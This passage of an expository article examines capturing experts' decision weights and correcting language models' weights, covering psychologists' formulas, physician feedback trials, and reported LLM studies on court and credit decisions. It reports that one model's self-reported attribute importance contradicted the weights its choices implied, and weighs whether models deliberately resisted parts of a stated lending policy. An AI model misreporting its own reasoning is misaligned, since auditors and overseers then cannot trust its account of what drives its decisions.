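| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical psychologist's formula | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Formula fitted to that average | 0.33 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate formula | 0.43 |
| Best possible weighted sum | 0.46 |

For 86 percent of the psychologists, the formula modelling their judgments was more accurate than they were. The figure was still 72 percent when Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest. For the typical psychologist, removing inconsistency raised accuracy by 0.07, and losing the valid reasoning that the formula didn't capture lowered it by almost 0.05.

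The formulas' advantage owes little to the psychologists' particular weights. Dawes tested random weights on the same task, and their predictions correlated 0.30 with the diagnosis, which is also better than the typical psychologist. Averaging all the psychologists' judgments worked better than replacing a typical psychologist with a formula, because it removed much of the noise and kept the reasoning they shared that the formulas missed. But it required 29 people to judge every patient. A language model can easily answer 29 times, but its repeated answers would share any mistake in its weights, whereas different psychologists' mistakes may partly cancel.

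Across all the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled, the formulas had an average accuracy of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the 0.64 from the lens model indices, and they acknowledge that only new cases can really test a formula. The formulas' gain over the judges was 0.11 for novices but only 0.01 for experts, whose judgments contained more valid reasoning that the formulas missed.

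Kaufmann and colleagues likewise found a gain of only 0.01 in medicine, from 0.40 to 0.41. They also report a medical gain of 0.36 after correcting for measurement error. This is the formulas' corrected value of 0.76 minus the doctors' uncorrected agreement of 0.40. Using the doctors' corrected agreement of 0.53 would reduce the gain to 0.23, and even this relies on the doubtful correction to *G* discussed earlier.

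Bootstrapping offers little to a language model that is already steady. In Karelaia and Hogarth's analysis, a judge whose *R* was 0.10 higher gained about 0.06 less from it. Bootstrapping also can't correct a wrong policy, because the formula copies the judge's weights and *G* stays the same. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a formula fitted to their decisions will repeat it.

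Once a researcher has captured the expert's weights, the formula can use them instead of the model's. The language model would extract each patient's urgency, benefit and remaining life from the notes, and the formula would determine the choice. This fixes both the noise and the weights, as long as the model extracts the attributes correctly. But the formula would leave out anything nobody coded, such as a mention of chest pain, so the model should refer unusual cases to a clinician.

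### Which feedback helps people

If the weights are wrong, the judge has to learn new ones. Psychologists have tested three main kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback gives the correct answer after each case. Cognitive feedback shows judges their own captured weights. Task information tells them how the cues really relate to the outcome, including the correct weights. Karelaia and Hogarth compared how much *G* × *R*, the judge's contribution to accuracy, improved over an average of about 100 practice cases:

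| Feedback | Tasks | *G* × *R* at the start | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Outcomes | 92 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Judge's own weights | 25 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Correct weights and other task information | 19 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The raw gains are misleading because the people who received task information started lowest and had the most room to improve. After adjusting for starting levels and features of the tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that task information added between 0.08 and 0.12 to the gain. Feedback about outcomes or about the judges' own weights had no reliable effect. No kind of feedback had a significant effect on accuracy itself, so even the case for stating the correct weights is modest.

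Outcome feedback is hard to learn from because many policies can produce the same answer. If the clinician gives the appointment to the less urgent patient, they may weight benefit heavily, weight remaining life heavily, or have chosen erratically. Seeing only one's own weights doesn't show what they should be. The two rheumatologists whose agreement rose from 0.64 to 0.76 had seen each other's weights as well as their own.

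The worked examples in Kohane's triage study, which resemble outcome feedback, improved agreement for only one of his three models. But the findings about people don't apply to training. Plunkett's group taught GPT-4o new weights by fine-tuning it on choices alone, just 50 per character. A developer who can fine-tune a model may therefore need only the expert's choices, while someone who can change only the prompt should probably state the weights.

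### Trials with physicians

Feedback can improve experienced doctors' judgments. In *Teaching Old Dogs New Tricks*, Wigton, Poses and colleagues (1990) asked 11 physicians in student health services to predict which simulated patients with sore throats would have a positive throat culture. The physicians attended a one-hour lecture, had three sessions of computer feedback on their judgments and received monthly reports of the percentage of cultures that were positive. Their predictions improved, but all the physicians received all three measures, so the result doesn't show how much the computer feedback contributed.

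Better judgments don't necessarily lead to different decisions. Poses, Cebul and Wigton (1995), in *You Can Lead a Horse to Water*, used data from a controlled trial at university clinics in Pennsylvania and Nebraska and concluded that improving doctors' estimates of the probability of strep throat may not affect their use of antibiotics. One possible reason is that a doctor who treats anyone with at least a 10 percent chance of infection will prescribe whether the estimate is 60 percent or 30. Similarly, a language model might learn to rate urgency as the clinician does and still choose the same patients as before, so the researcher should test the choices again after any correction.

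A more recent experiment found a benefit from outcome feedback. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, 125 Dutch interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. One group received no feedback, another learned whether each diagnosis was right, and a third also learned why. On 10 further X-rays without feedback, confidence explained 5 percent of the variation in accuracy in the first group, 12 percent in the second and 19 percent in the third, so the explanations seem to have helped more than the outcomes alone. This doesn't contradict the earlier research, because knowing when one is likely to be right is a different skill from weighing cues correctly.

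### Stating a court's weights

Weller and Barkett tried two of these remedies on language models. Their first study used the 1,000 fair-trial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, half of which found a violation. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case as 45 yes-or-no features on matters such as delay, access to a lawyer and the integrity of the tribunal. Ten models then judged the coded cases under three conditions. In the baseline, they had no guidance. In the second, the prompt described each feature as a strong, moderate or weak indicator according to the court's captured weights. In the third, Weller and Barkett showed each model how its baseline weights differed from the court's and told it to correct itself.

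Neither a model's price nor its general benchmark scores predicted how well its baseline weights matched the court's, as measured by the cosine. GPT-5.4-mini, which had coded the cases, came first, but Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 were almost level with it, so its role as coder probably made little difference. Stating the court's weights had these effects:

| Model | Baseline cosine | With the court's weights stated | Significant gain |
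|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.84 | 0.89 | No |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | 0.87 | No |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.59 | 0.77 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.06 | 0.63 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.21 | 0.70 | Yes |

None of the other five models improved significantly. That isn't surprising for Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Gemma 4, which started between 0.71 and 0.84. But Mistral Large and DeepSeek-v3.2 started at 0.08 and 0.06, with nearly as much room to improve as Claude Haiku 4.5. So a sentence about each feature can greatly change one model's policy without doing much for another that starts about as far from the target.

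Showing the models their own deviations was riskier. It raised Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.70, slightly more than stating the weights did, but lowered Grok 4.1 Fast from 0.84 to 0.50. Grok's policy was already close to the court's, and telling it to correct itself evidently disturbed that policy. This is a good reason to measure *G* before intervening.

In the court data, models with weights closer to the court's tended to reach its verdict more often. Across the ten models and three conditions, the cosine between the model's weights and the court's correlated 0.85 with the share of cases in which their verdicts matched.

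### Stating a bank's weights

The second study applied the same procedure to the German credit data, using five of the models. As earlier sections explained, a regression predicted the models' own choices very well (AUC 0.91 to 0.94), while their weights hardly matched the bank's at all. This is the pattern of low *G* and steady choices, so averaging or bootstrapping would have changed very little. Correcting the weights was the right remedy to try, but it mostly failed:

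| Model | Baseline cosine | With the bank's weights stated | Shown its own deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.03 | 0.21 | −0.08 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.04 | 0.08 | excluded |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.25 | −0.06 | −0.15 |

Every model moved closer to the bank when given the weights in the prompt, but none got above 0.21, and their accuracy stayed near chance. Weller and Barkett excluded one result for Grok because it had overcorrected. After feedback that it approved fewer applicants than the 70 percent in the historical data, its approval rate jumped from 37.5 to 99.5 percent.

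The stated weights changed the models' weights on some attributes much more than on others. The models' average relative weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, on loan length from 0.06 to 0.18, and on loan size from 0.08 to 0.16. Their average weight on personal status and sex hardly changed (0.08 to 0.07), although the bank's was 0.16. The bank's weight on being a foreign worker was 0.13, but four of the five models reduced theirs (Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 0.15 to 0.03), and Grok's stayed at 0.08.

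Some of this drop is an artefact, because Weller and Barkett scale each list of coefficients to the same length, so larger weights on some attributes shrink the others. The three increases alone would have lowered the average foreign-worker weight from 0.11 to about 0.10, but it fell to 0.05.

The models' self-reported weights differed from those implied by their choices. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8 percent of cases, but this attribute had little weight in its choices. An auditor who relied on the labels would have wrongly concluded that the model relied heavily on it.

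### Why the models didn't adopt the bank's policy

Weller and Barkett discuss several explanations. Safety training may have taught the models not to base credit decisions on sex or nationality, in which case they ignored those parts of the policy for a good reason. Or they may be unable to adopt an arbitrary policy from a prompt, whether or not it is ethical. The prompt may also have left out too much of what the bank knew, and the models may be bad at credit decisions.

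The large increases for the checking account and the loan suggest that the models could generally follow the prompt. But the prompt's wording could be another explanation for the results on the protected attributes. It described weights only as strong, moderate or weak, and an attribute with a weight of 0.13 may well have counted as weak, in which case a model that relied on it less was following the instructions. The fairest comparison is with permitted attributes that the bank weighted similarly, such as length of employment (0.17), property (0.16) and housing (0.16). If the models adopted those weights but not the protected ones, deliberate resistance would be a much better explanation.

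An experiment with invented banks could show why a model fails to adopt a policy's weights. One bank's policy would give a large weight to something harmless and arbitrary, such as owning a telephone, and another's would give the same weight to nationality. If the model adopts the telephone rule but not the nationality rule, the cause is the nationality rule's content. If it adopts neither, it probably can't follow unfamiliar weights.

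### What the credit data record

The data raise a more basic problem, which Weller and Barkett don't discuss. They describe the ratings as the bank's decisions, but according to the corrected version of the data, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), each rating records whether the borrower kept to the loan contract. Their reading is understandable, because the release they cite, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), says only that it classifies people as good or bad credit risks. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, adds that everyone in the sample had already been granted a loan, between 1973 and 1975.

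The weights that Weller and Barkett attribute to the bank are therefore those that best predict repayment among people the bank had accepted. A low cosine shows that the models predicted repayment badly, but it is almost no evidence about whether they share the loan officers' values. The 70 percent figure given to Grok was the share of good loans in a sample that deliberately included extra bad ones, not an approval rate.

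The weight of 0.13 on being a foreign worker also can't show how the officers treated foreigners. If the officers lent to foreign workers only when an application was exceptionally strong in ways the data don't record, the foreign workers who got loans would repay unusually reliably. The regression would then give foreign-worker status a favourable weight, even though the officers had discriminated against foreign workers.

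The older release also mislabels several attributes. Its coding of foreign workers is reversed, so fewer than 5 percent of the borrowers appear to be German, when fewer than 5 percent were foreign. Sex is impossible to recover, because one code covers both single men and women who are or have been married. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* notes that the reversed label doesn't affect numerical results, since a regression uses only the codes, but a language model reads the labels. If the uncorrected labels went into the prompts, a model that penalised "foreign workers" was actually penalising Germans, and sensible reasoning about other mislabelled attributes could also have led to wrong answers. That might help explain why GPT-5.4-nano was right on only 44 percent of a balanced set of 600 cases, which is too far below half to be chance.

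The models responded differently to different parts of the stated policy, whatever the ratings mean. But the study can't show that they rejected a real bank's discriminatory policy. The estimated weights on foreign-worker status are also imprecise, because fewer than 50 of the 1,000 borrowers were foreign workers.

### When closer matching is the wrong aim

If the ratings had been real decisions, a model with a cosine of 1 would have copied any discrimination along with the bank's sound judgments about risk. Weller and Barkett therefore distinguish two uses of captured weights. When the standard is legitimate, as they consider the court's to be, the weights show how far a model is from it and what to correct. When the standard is contested, the weights are more useful for auditing what the institution and the model rely on, without assuming that either is right.

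Matching weights correlated with accuracy in the court data, but not reliably in the credit data, where removing GPT-5.4-nano lowered the correlation from 0.77 to 0.36. Weller and Barkett also suggest that contested standards explain this difference, and they propose testing the idea on clinical guidelines, hiring criteria and audit standards. A simpler explanation is that the credit cosines covered a much narrower range, from −0.25 to 0.21, which weakens any correlation.

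An institution that wants a model to follow most of its past policy can remove the objectionable part first. The safest way is to fit the regression with the protected attribute included, then set that attribute's weight to zero. If the attribute were left out of the regression, other attributes correlated with it could stand in for it. Suppose a bank's officers take 2 points off every foreign applicant and don't care about housing. If 40 percent of renters and 10 percent of owners are foreign, a regression without nationality would score renters 0.6 points lower than owners. A model that learned this policy would indirectly disadvantage foreigners, and it would also disadvantage German renters.

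Clinicians' policies can need the same editing. Some of the Plymouth doctors, for example, prescribed less readily to smokers because they disapproved of them. A language model that ignored smoking would have a lower *G* with those doctors, and a developer who trained it to raise *G* would train it to count smoking against patients too. Before they see the model's weights, the people responsible for the standard should decide which of the expert's weights the model should copy. Otherwise they can too easily excuse the model's differences from the expert, or train away the ones that were improvements.
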